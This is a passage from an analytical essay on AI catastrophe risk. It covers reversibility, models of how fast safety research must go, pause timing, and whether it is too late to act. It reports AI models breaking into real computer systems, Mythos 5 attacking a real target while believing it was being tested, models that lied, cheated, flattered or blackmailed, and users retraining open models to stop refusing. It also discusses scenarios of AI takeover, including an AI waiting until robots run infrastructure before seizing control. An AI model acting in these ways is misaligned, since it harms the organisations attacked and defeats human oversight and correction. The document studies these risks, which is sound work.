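A model might also stop itself. Anthropic reports that an internal research model ended its attack when it realised that the target was real, while Claude Opus 4.7 realised the same thing and carried on. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then rejected the idea, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was fake. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Still, Mythos 5 did real damage because it wrongly believed it was in a test, which is a different problem from the usual worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

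### Published weights

Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's first openly accessible model in years for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Samaa TV, *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*). OpenAI published the model the following month.

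If someone finds a dangerous ability after a model is published, its developer can warn people and release a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. Users can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. People then have to stop the harm by other means, for instance by fixing the software that attackers are using the model to break into.

In November 2026, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. A company can close a resold account when it finds one, but it can't cut off access to an open model.

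The attacks were nevertheless mostly familiar, though faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. So the irreversible step has not yet led to irrecoverable harm. But the agency's judgement covers only attacks so far, by models that will soon be out of date, and a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus would be much harder to defend against.

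### The ozone layer

The repair of the ozone layer shows how slow a successful recovery can be. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit CFC production under the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries had ended nearly all of their production by 1996, and developing countries had done the same by 2010.

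The damage continued after production stopped, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, phasing out the chemicals took another 23 years, and full recovery is expected almost 80 years after the treaty.

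People had that much time because chlorine, as Crutzen noted, damages ozone slowly. NASA scientists later simulated a world without the treaty, and even there it took until 2065 for about two-thirds of the ozone to disappear.

The treaty has also had to deal with cheating. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, began to rise again in about 2012, and scientists reported the rise in 2018. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. That delay of several years was tolerable for ozone, but under an agreement to hold back AI, it could give a violator enough time to build the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

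### Locks changed in advance

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced on 5 December 2026 that the companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

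The repair can start at once because those newer standards already exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited proposals in 2016 and published the first three finished standards in August 2024. It was preparing for quantum computers, but the replacements are useful whatever breaks the old algorithms. If the search had begun only in December 2026 and taken as long, the first standards would have arrived around the middle of 2034.

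Organisations still have to install the replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, and many hospitals, banks and government offices will probably take longer. The replacements also cannot protect information that someone has already copied. A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it can read them.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for this problem. If information has to stay secret for x years, and switching to new cryptography takes y years, it is at risk whenever

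x + y > z,

where z is the number of years until an attacker can break the old cryptography. Suppose medical records have to stay private for 30 years and a hospital needs five years to switch. The old cryptography must then hold for at least 35 years. If it fails after ten, then any records copied before the switch will be readable 20 years or more too soon.

How far this applies to the December discovery depends on details the companies have withheld. A weakness in encryption could expose old messages, whereas a weakness only in digital signatures, which prove who sent something, would let attackers forge new messages but not read old ones.

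Both sides can use this case. People who favour correction can point out that the companies found the fault before criminals were known to have used it, and that a remedy was ready. People who favour early work can answer that the remedy existed because mathematicians had spent years on a danger that had not yet appeared. This second point seems stronger to the extent that the repair could not have been hurried. The case also shows that preparation can help against a threat nobody had predicted.

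### Harms that may have no repair

Nobody can undo an extinction, so noticing the danger helps only while people can still prevent it. An engineered virus could make extinction unavoidable while it was still spreading without symptoms.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down. It need not kill anyone at first. Whether it is permanent depends on how much the systems still need people. If human workers run the power stations and chip factories, they can resist. Resistance would be much harder once robots do that work, so an AI that wanted to keep control would have good reason to wait until then before taking it.

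Everyone may notice a permanent concentration of power and still be unable to stop it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and workers, who can change sides. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Romania for 24 years, lost power within days once the army turned against him. A ruler whose soldiers were obedient machines would not face that risk. If AI also did most of the work, the ruler would not need popular support to keep the economy running.

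Such a dictatorship might not last forever, because rulers die, their heirs quarrel, and foreign governments may have AI of their own. Nobody knows from experience how well AI would protect a dictatorship against these dangers. But permanence may be the wrong standard for the people living under it, since a dictatorship that lasts 80 years would outlast most of them.

Protecting against one of these harms can make another more likely. Carlsmith, for example, worries that supervised AI projects could enable a human takeover. Similarly, publishing a model's weights means that a would-be dictator cannot easily confiscate them, but also that nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous.

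### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative AI catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, while an accumulative one is a series of smaller harms that wear society down until it can no longer recover. The three-part test works differently for each.

If an AI system seized control of the internet and the power grid in a day, a company that took 72 days to notice would be too late to stop it, and so would a treaty that took 13 years. People would have to prevent the seizure or already have defences that worked without human decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of sudden catastrophe in mind, and they write in *If Anyone Builds It* that superintelligences "don't give warning shots".

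In an accumulating catastrophe, people may be able to notice and undo each harm in time, but not all of them together. For example, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The October rate is about 1,600 a month. If investigators could deal with 300 a month, they would have kept up in the spring, but in the autumn they would fall behind by 1,300 cases every month, even if no breach was worse than before.

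*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever rebels. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and that need could shrink as AI gradually takes over those roles. There would be many signs and years in which to act, but no particular moment when action became urgent. The process would also be hard to stop because each step would be profitable for somebody.

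Slow and sudden dangers can also combine. A country that has spent ten years handing its hospitals, factories and air defences to AI can't easily switch the AI off when something goes wrong, so a sudden failure that it would once have survived might now be fatal.

The cases of 2025 and 2026 offer plenty of support for the view that errors can be corrected, since the damage so far has been small and companies have responded to it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in four days and never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins and told those affected. After the false tip, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked.

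People who want safety work finished first point out that the break-ins went undetected for months, and that the same company's first search missed one, even though the models were not trying to hide them. CFCs did not involve concealment either, so neither case shows how quickly people would notice an AI that was hiding its actions. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which supports an immediate halt to more capable general AI, concedes that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harms from today's AI are so different from the harms it predicts. Waiting is reasonable for someone who expects a catastrophe to accumulate gradually, since more evidence should arrive while people can still use it. If the catastrophe is sudden, the evidence that would convince them may not arrive until it happens.

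Part of this disagreement can be measured. A company could have one team secretly train a model to misbehave in some harmless way, and time how long a second team took to discover the misbehaviour. If the second team reliably found it within hours, even when the model acted to avoid detection, the case for correcting errors as they appear would be much stronger. If the team needed months, or never found it, developers would have less reason to trust a model just because no one had found a problem with it. Neither result would show how well the team would do with a model much more capable than the ones it had practised on.

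## How fast safety research must go to meet a deadline

If people would notice a failure too late to undo it, they have to prevent it. Whether they can do so in time depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the risk. A short delay may be enough if research reduces the risk quickly, but if progress is slow, most of the risk may remain even after years of delay.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how productive research must be for a government to keep two promises at once. The first is that the danger in any month will stay under a ceiling. The second is that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. The government has to make both promises before it knows how productive the research will be.

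### Hazard and protection

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan measures the danger by the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at 0.01 a month for a year, the total hazard is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A total hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of about 75%.

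Some of the hazard comes from operating the current model, which has new chances to escape control every month. Gan calls this state hazard. Advancing to a stronger model adds step hazard, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. A company that takes twice as long to make the same progress is exposed to state hazard for twice as long, but its total step hazard stays the same.

Safety research lowers both:

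hazard rate = (h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the current model's state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by 0.69, the hazard halves. What researchers learn from today's model also protects people from later ones, as long as it still applies to them.

### Seventeen months of work

Gan's example begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Those figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them only "for the sake of example". Progress accelerates as AI speeds up research, so three-quarters of that risk falls in the last three months.

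The combined hazard rate for three leading companies can be at most 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times.

In the example, a company normally gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, close to the 6% that Anthropic reported for July. At that level, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so halving the hazard takes about eight months. Moving all the company's computing power to safety would make research only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and all the halvings together would take 17.2 months.

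The company has 30 months, 18 of normal development and 12 of permitted delay. The research would take 17.2 months at the assumed productivity. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months and miss the deadline. To finish in time, productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed figure. A government that can't rule out a lower productivity can't guarantee both promises, whatever policy it chooses.

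A productivity of 0.57 might still not be enough, because the calculation assumes that every chip is used for safety research for the full 30 months, which leaves none for developing the final model.

### Learn, then replay

Gan's proposed policy, "learn-then-replay", gets close to that limit. The company first spends a year only on safety research, without making its models more capable. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, reaching every stage exactly a year later.

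A company whose computing power is growing can devote a larger share of it to safety research while development continues. In the example, the company's supply doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. Development that would have taken 50% of its chips then takes 12.5%, leaving 87.5% available for safety research.

This policy keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because development brings back step hazard, which doubles the hazard at the final stage, so researchers must halve the hazard once more. Gan's results don't establish whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

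The policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe over the whole period at a productivity of 0.69, and 2% at the assumed productivity, compared with 75% at full speed in the original example. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The model assumes that computing power keeps doubling even during this interruption. A company would struggle to pay for that with no customers, so a government would probably have to help.

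Better evidence would reduce the loss to customers. If a government knew that research was at least as productive as assumed, the company could spend 7.5 months learning and then give 21% of its computing power to development, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year value, and the risk would again be about 8%.

Total risk can be high even if the hazard rate stays below the ceiling. A constant hazard rate of 0.0492 per month would give a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. Gan's policy carries much less risk because the hazard rate stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

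The AI Futures Project concedes that even its own example limit, 1% a month for each company, is enormously high in one sense. American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Lowering Gan's ceiling to the same hourly rate would take about 16 more halvings, or almost four years at 2.9 months per halving.

### When later research beats earlier research

A pause gives researchers time to learn, but people remain exposed to the current model in the meantime. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, m the small fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w the hazard the current model adds each month. A short pause lowers the risk if m × A is greater than w. At the start of Gan's example, a month of research at the usual level removes about 0.12 of hazard, while the current model adds only 0.002. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and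 so little hazard lies ahead, that pausing for a month does more harm than good.

Two things could make it better to wait. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and lessons from weak models might stop applying to strong ones. To weigh these against the cost, Gan compares two pauses of equal length, one starting at date t₁ and the other at a later date t₂. After either pause, the company follows the same path until development ends at T. The later pause leaves less total hazard if, and only if,

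∫ from t₂ to T of λ(e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂)) du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(1 − e^(−z₁)) du + E₂ − E₁.

Here λ is the hazard rate at each date u without a pause, z₁ and z₂ are the extra knowledge from the early and late pauses that still applies at that date, and E₁ and E₂ are the hazards people face during those pauses. The left side is the additional protection that the later pause gives after t₂. The right side is the protection lost before t₂, plus any extra danger from pausing with a more capable model.

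For example, suppose the total hazard is 0.3 between the two dates and 1.0 after t₂. An early pause would halve both amounts, while a late one would cut only the second, by 70%. Waiting would therefore remove 0.2 more hazard after t₂ but 0.15 less before it. Waiting is still slightly better if the late pause itself is more dangerous by 0.02, but worse if it is more dangerous by 0.1.

The table applies the condition to a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario, during which the company moves its development chips to safety research. Without a pause, the risk is 75% in every row.

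| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

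Even if research becomes three times as productive, the company should still pause immediately as long as its early findings remain useful. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of those findings also stop applying, and then it lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%. This weakens the case for deferring safety work simply because it will go faster later. Supporters of deferral can reply that a threefold improvement is small compared with the burst of progress in Bostrom's "safety windfall", and that a large enough jump would make waiting the better choice.

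A monthly ceiling also limits how long the company can wait, because a pause cannot undo a breach that has already happened. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and the assumptions in the last row, the company can keep both promises only by starting its pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it pauses earlier, researchers learn too little to protect people from the final models, and if it pauses later, the hazard has already passed the ceiling.

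### If safety research achieves little

Slowing down can increase the risk if researchers learn nothing useful in the extra time, because the company passes through the same steps but spends longer with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, a government limit of 7.7% of computing power for capabilities research delays the final stage by a year. If safety research has no effect, this limit raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

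Even then, a year-long pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points. The company spends the pause with an early model that is fairly safe, then resumes with much more computing power, so it spends less time with each of the dangerous models that follow. This result depends on Gan's assumption that hurrying does not make each step more dangerous. Bostrom and others doubt that assumption, which is why they fear a sudden leap after a pause.

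Strict ceilings also work badly when safety research is unproductive. Gan finds that if research were a quarter as productive as assumed, keeping to the ceiling would delay development by 52 months. If the full-speed risk were still 75%, the ceiling would raise it by 20 points, because the monthly hazard, though lower, would last for so many more months. Reserving a fixed 25% of computing power for safety research would instead lower the risk by 15 points and keep the delay to a year.

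### The guesses behind the numbers

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan derives the central figure of 8.3% from the AI Futures Project's guesses that the risk is 75% and that a system of independent risk assessments could cut it to about 40%. Gan then assumes that this system is equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates how productive research would have to be to produce the same fall.

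Many people put the risk well below 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. When Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69, but the ceiling falls from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018 respectively.

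The thresholds stay the same because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the danger, so the final model always starts 57 times too dangerous. If the government kept the original ceiling of 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 5%, the final model's state hazard would be only about twice the ceiling, and halving it roughly once would be enough. People who think the risk is low can therefore accept Gan's mathematics and still conclude that safety research has plenty of time, unless they want a much stricter ceiling.

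The results depend more on whether early lessons still apply later. If half of the early knowledge no longer applies by the end, the threshold for learn-then-replay rises from 0.69 to 1.07, above the productivity Gan assumed. A slower transition, with development taking 36 months at full speed instead of 18, would lower the threshold to 0.59, but customers would lose 43% of five-year value instead of 13%.

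### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In Gan's model, people know how dangerous each system is but not how quickly research can make it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a government that does not know whether the technology is harmful. People can learn by doing, which means developing or deploying more of the technology and observing what happens, but this risks an irreversible mistake. They can also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear and scientists can study what already exists, but this delays the benefits.

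In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company takes more risk than society would like, either because it captures an unusually large share of the gains or because others bear much of the harm. The company may also know more than the government, which can't tell exactly what the company has learned or how much risk it will accept. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that leaves society best off in the worst case, where the company's knowledge and preferences are as unhelpful as possible.

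The answer is a cap on how far the company may scale up, which the government adjusts as new evidence arrives. At each date, the government sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. The company pays nothing as long as it stays within the cap.

In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the government doesn't, so no rule can do better than the government's own choice. The cap does at least as well as that choice. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets what the government would have chosen. If the company goes slower, it probably has a good reason. Suppose a step forward would bring society a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, while the company would gain 20 or lose 5. The company will take the step if it thinks the chance of a good outcome is above 20%, but the step is worth taking for society only if the chance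 is above 50%. So if the company thinks the chance is too low to go ahead, it is too low for society as well.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, under their assumptions, this is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and never gives the government reason to abandon it later. Under some other rules, a company could change its behaviour now to influence what the government does next. Their result also holds if waiting gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe.

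This is a good argument for adjusting limits as evidence comes in, but it doesn't show how strict they should be. It also depends on the government being able to enforce its cap and knowing how society values the possible outcomes. In their June 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature, because people had learned a great deal from further scaling without significant harm. The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

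Earlier economists usually studied one kind of learning at a time. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that society learns about dangers as time passes. They find that adoption should be gradual, and that faster technical progress can justify slower adoption when harms are large and grow with the technology's productivity. Joshua Gans argued in 2025 that if people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption can be better because it reveals the harms sooner, especially if people can still reverse course. The disagreement is largely about which harms people can discover safely through use. They can safely discover flattery in a chatbot this way, but they might not be able to safely discover a first loss of control.

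### The safety tax

AI researchers sometimes call the extra work needed to make a system safe its safety tax. If a company needs 100 units of work to build a model and 10 more to make it safe, the tax is 10%.

The safety tax, meaning the extra effort needed to make an AI system safe, probably changes as capabilities grow. A weak model can do little harm, so it needs few safeguards. Some researchers expect the tax to be highest for mildly or moderately superhuman AI, because it would be dangerous before people had a mature theory of how to control it. By the time much stronger systems arrived, researchers and their AI assistants might have found general methods that reduced the effort needed.

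During the middle period, AI could also speed up capabilities research much more than safety research, because safety research involves more fuzzy tasks. If so, 5% of computing power might be enough for years and then fall far short for several critical months. Companies would need to agree in advance to devote more to safety, since they would have little time to negotiate once the danger was obvious. This is speculative, because nobody has yet had to make a superintelligence safe.

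The tax is also hard to measure because some safety research makes models more capable. In one version of Gan's scenario, a fifth of the computing power for safety also advances capabilities, and a year's pause lowers the risk by 49 points instead of 55. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the results of their required safety research and, by default, the code. A company that secretly used that research time to improve its models would then share the improvements with its competitors. But full publication might stop researchers from testing safety methods on a company's most valuable systems, so the Project would allow exceptions.

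### Counting person-years

Comparing safety work with earlier engineering projects is another way to estimate how long it will take. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has drawn the possible difficulty of AI safety as a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the mathematical problem P versus NP in between.

An alignment researcher used AI models to roughly estimate the person-years of work for points on that scale. Making steam engines reasonably safe took an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900, mostly by boiler inspectors. Rocketry up to the end of Apollo took an estimated 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years. People have so far spent an estimated 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on AI safety and alignment.

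If AI safety is as hard as steam engine safety, these ranges mean that researchers could have done anywhere from an eighth of the work needed to more than enough. If it is as hard as Apollo, they have done less than 1%. The Apollo comparison is uneven because its figure covers all of rocketry, not just safety.

The same researcher guesses that alignment is 10 to 20% finished. If the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, the total work done will be two and a half times as large in five years, which would bring alignment to 25 to 50%. If growth rose to 50% a year, the total would be four times as large, which would bring it to 40 to 80%. These figures assume that progress is proportional to labour, which may not be true. P versus NP is on the scale because some problems need a new idea more than additional people. AI could also supply millions of person-years of labour very quickly, but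 people would still have to check the results.

Person-years are therefore a poor measure of protection. The boiler inspectors worked on a danger they understood, but some alignment work may turn out to have been on the wrong problem. The estimates also give little indication of how many steps researchers must do one after another.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. If the whole difference came from those ten years, each year would remove about a quarter of the remaining hazard, compared with 64% a year in Gan's example (8.3% a month). The two estimates may not contradict each other, because Greenblatt's plans also differ in political support and company investment, and Gan's figure is for a period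 of much more capable AI. But they show little agreement about how much a year of safety work reduces the risk.

### What researchers have measured

Measurements from 2026 show that AI is making research faster, though they seldom separate safety work from the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a corresponding figure of about four. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But the productivity figures are people's own estimates, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. A randomised trial that gave some researchers a stronger model than others would provide better evidence.

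The experiments in automated alignment come closest to measuring safety productivity directly. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in 60 hours. If the hazard had fallen by the same proportion, that would be about one and a half halvings, and Gan's 5.8 halvings would take less than ten days at that rate. We shouldn't expect the hazard to fall that fast, because Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so a better test score may reflect a much smaller reduction in danger than it suggests.

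The safety tax in these experiments is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues checked that their methods preserved a model's performance in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, but they acknowledge that the methods may have damaged abilities they did not test. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

The experiments give some evidence on whether early lessons last, which matters a great deal in Gan's model. The best methods from Anthropic's second experiment still worked on larger models, but the best method from the first made no clear difference to a much larger model. Two experiments are too few to show what proportion of safety knowledge will carry over to stronger systems.

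A company could measure how quickly safety methods become less effective by choosing a set of methods in advance, applying them unchanged to several generations of models, and recording how many serious faults remain in each. This would not measure how well the methods work against faults that the models have learned to hide.

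## Whether it is ever too late to start

If safety work needs several years and a dangerous system may arrive sooner, some people conclude that there is no point in starting. Others answer that it is never too late, which can mean any of three things:

1. Some useful work remains until a permanent loss has happened.
2. People can repair any failure afterwards.
3. Starting later loses nothing.

Starting late can be worthwhile even if waiting does harm, some of it irreversible. Richard Doll and colleagues followed British doctors for 50 years and found that smokers who quit at 60 gained about three years of life, while those who quit at 30 gained about ten. Quitting at 60 therefore helps, but it doesn't cure a cancer that has already developed, and a smoker who waits from 30 to 60 loses about seven years. Likewise, AI researchers may still have useful work to do next year, but that doesn't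 mean they can repair whatever goes wrong before then, or that waiting a year is harmless.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, made the most modest of these claims on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *AI Timelines and Human Psychology*. She suggested that maybe it is never too late, a thought she called "kind of cheesy", and that a broader conversation makes someone more likely to have a good idea.

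Adrià Garriga-Alonso comes closest to saying that people can repair any failure. He quit a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his view that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He reasons that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. His optimism therefore doesn't cover a failure in which one system did gain such an advantage. Yudkowsky considers that kind of failure in *AGI Ruin*, where he contrasts the first critical try at alignment with ordinary science, which usually has "unlimited retries".

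Hardly anyone says outright that starting later loses nothing, but Ord describes an older view that comes close in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Before ChatGPT, some people saw no sign that human-level AI would arrive within 30 years and called any work on controlling it premature, which implies that the work could wait without loss. This was doubtful even with 30 years to go because, as Ord had argued in 2014, training people and choosing the right direction are most valuable early. The view is harder to defend now that many of those who expected a long wait think human-level AI is 10 or 20 years away.

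### Too late while everything looks normal

The claim that some useful work remains until a permanent loss is the most plausible of the three, but it depends on what counts as the loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the important date is not when AI takes political control. It is when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly, which could be years earlier. He gives three examples:

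- A company has a superhuman AI that it still keeps contained. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy, and they make so much money that political opposition to slowing them down is too strong to overcome.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but rival factions have used it to make politics so tribal that no government or company will take warnings about AI seriously.

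In the last example, no AI can yet take over anything. Shops and hospitals could be working normally, and alignment researchers could be publishing good papers that nobody with any power would read.

If the permanent loss is the takeover itself, Kokotajlo's examples show that it can become too late for useful work before the takeover happens. If the loss is the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, the claim that they can act until then is true by definition.

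The political examples are less final than the one about a superhuman AI, because political opposition can weaken. In September 2026 the heads of three companies publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, although each stood to profit from going faster. Kokotajlo evidently doesn't think the point of no return has passed either, since in July the AI Futures Project was still recommending Plan A, its proposal for a ten-year slowdown.

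Kokotajlo also accepts that influence might disappear over several years instead of in a day, and that the loss may already have begun. In that case, safety work becomes less useful the longer it is delayed, but there is no single date after which it is useless. Suppose safety researchers lose a fifth of their remaining influence each year. Work they finish in three years would then do about half as much good as the same work finished today, and work they finish in five years would do about a third as much.

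Nobody can observe the point of no return directly, so people have to decide without knowing whether they have passed it. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that they have passed it should value further work at 30% of what it would otherwise be worth. This lower value is a reason to stop only if they have something better to do with their time.

### How much effort still changes

Ryan Greenblatt thinks people can still change the outcome a great deal. He told Transformer that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his tentative estimates. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and at about 7% with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown.

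The difference is 38 percentage points, so a campaign that made such an agreement one percentage point more likely would lower the risk by 0.38 points. That is a large effect for what might be a small group of people. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but even someone who thinks they are too optimistic by a factor of two has good reason not to despair.

They don't support waiting. If governments sign the agreement only when a dangerous system is almost finished, they may not be able to delay development for the ten years that the 7% figure assumes.

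Extra safety work matters less to people who already think the risk is low. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. On his figures, safety work could lower the risk by at most eight percentage points. But most people would still try to reduce a 5% chance of dying if they could.

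Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is also much more optimistic than he was. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls being nervous enough in early 2025 to write his colleagues a memo. Companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success, and some of the resulting models lied and cheated. Within about six months, newer Claude models did far better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Some fairly simple extra training reduced the rate of the kind of misbehaviour that included blackmail to almost zero.

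Leike still warns that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved". Researchers can currently read and understand what models do, which he calls working "on easy mode". They have yet to align a system whose actions they don't understand, and they may have little time to learn how if AI speeds up its own development. The improvement he describes is good evidence that a few months of work can matter, at least for faults that people can measure. But later Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during tests, so good audit results did not rule out serious trouble.

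### "Have we already lost?"

In April 2026 a safety researcher asked on the LessWrong forum whether the field had already passed the point of no return. *Have we already lost?* (2026) defines this as the point after which disaster is both likely and effectively outside the AI safety community's control. The writer answered no but found it striking that the question now felt unavoidable.

The series begins with the plan that many in the field followed in 2024. They would buy time, mainly through companies' voluntary promises to stop if their models became dangerous. They would then get useful research from AI that was powerful but still controllable, and turn that research into technical and political solutions. The writer thinks people put the least effort into working out this last step.

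By 2026 much of the plan had gone badly. According to the second part of *Have we already lost?*, other companies' promises were mostly weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had since loosened its own. AI was advancing fast enough that nobody could rule out the nearly full automation of coding by 2028. The most ambitious research programmes, such as attempts to explain exactly how a model's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour, had not produced major results. Anthropic employed more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so a mistake by one company could mislead most of the field. The American administration was openly hostile to AI safety.

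The third part of *Have we already lost?* gives reasons for hope. AI's dangers had become concrete, and people tend to be more reasonable about concrete dangers than about abstract arguments. The American public remained very suspicious of AI, and most government safety institutes and company safety teams had survived. Anthropic's models had caught up with OpenAI's, which made it more plausible that a company concerned with safety could lead. Improvised alignment methods had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected, and no model had deliberately sabotaged a laboratory's work.

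One reader disputed the definition, because other people may still be able to steer events if the AI safety community no longer can. The objection also applies to Kokotajlo's argument, because he defines the point of no return by what people working to reduce the risk can do. A government that had ignored them for years could still act after an accident of its own.

Other readers questioned particular reasons on both lists. One thought it was an exaggeration to say that the field didn't exist independently of Anthropic. Another answered that this was plausible for technical work, and a third explained that many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in the small models that outsiders can study. The writer had suggested that European governments might now resist a reckless American project, since they had sent troops to defend Greenland. One reader pointed out that they had sent only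 about 200, and another asked what a European leader could do to slow Anthropic. That reader's best suggestion was that the Netherlands could refuse to supply the equipment that Taiwan uses to make chips. A reader also warned that the public is angry mostly about jobs and electricity, so the resulting laws might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Events soon changed both lists. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the absence of sabotage was less reassuring. But by the end of November, the White House had set up its hotline with China and Anthropic had delayed a training run. A researcher who gave up in April would have relied on an assessment that was out of date within months, though none of these events shows that the field is winning.

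### How the forecasts have moved

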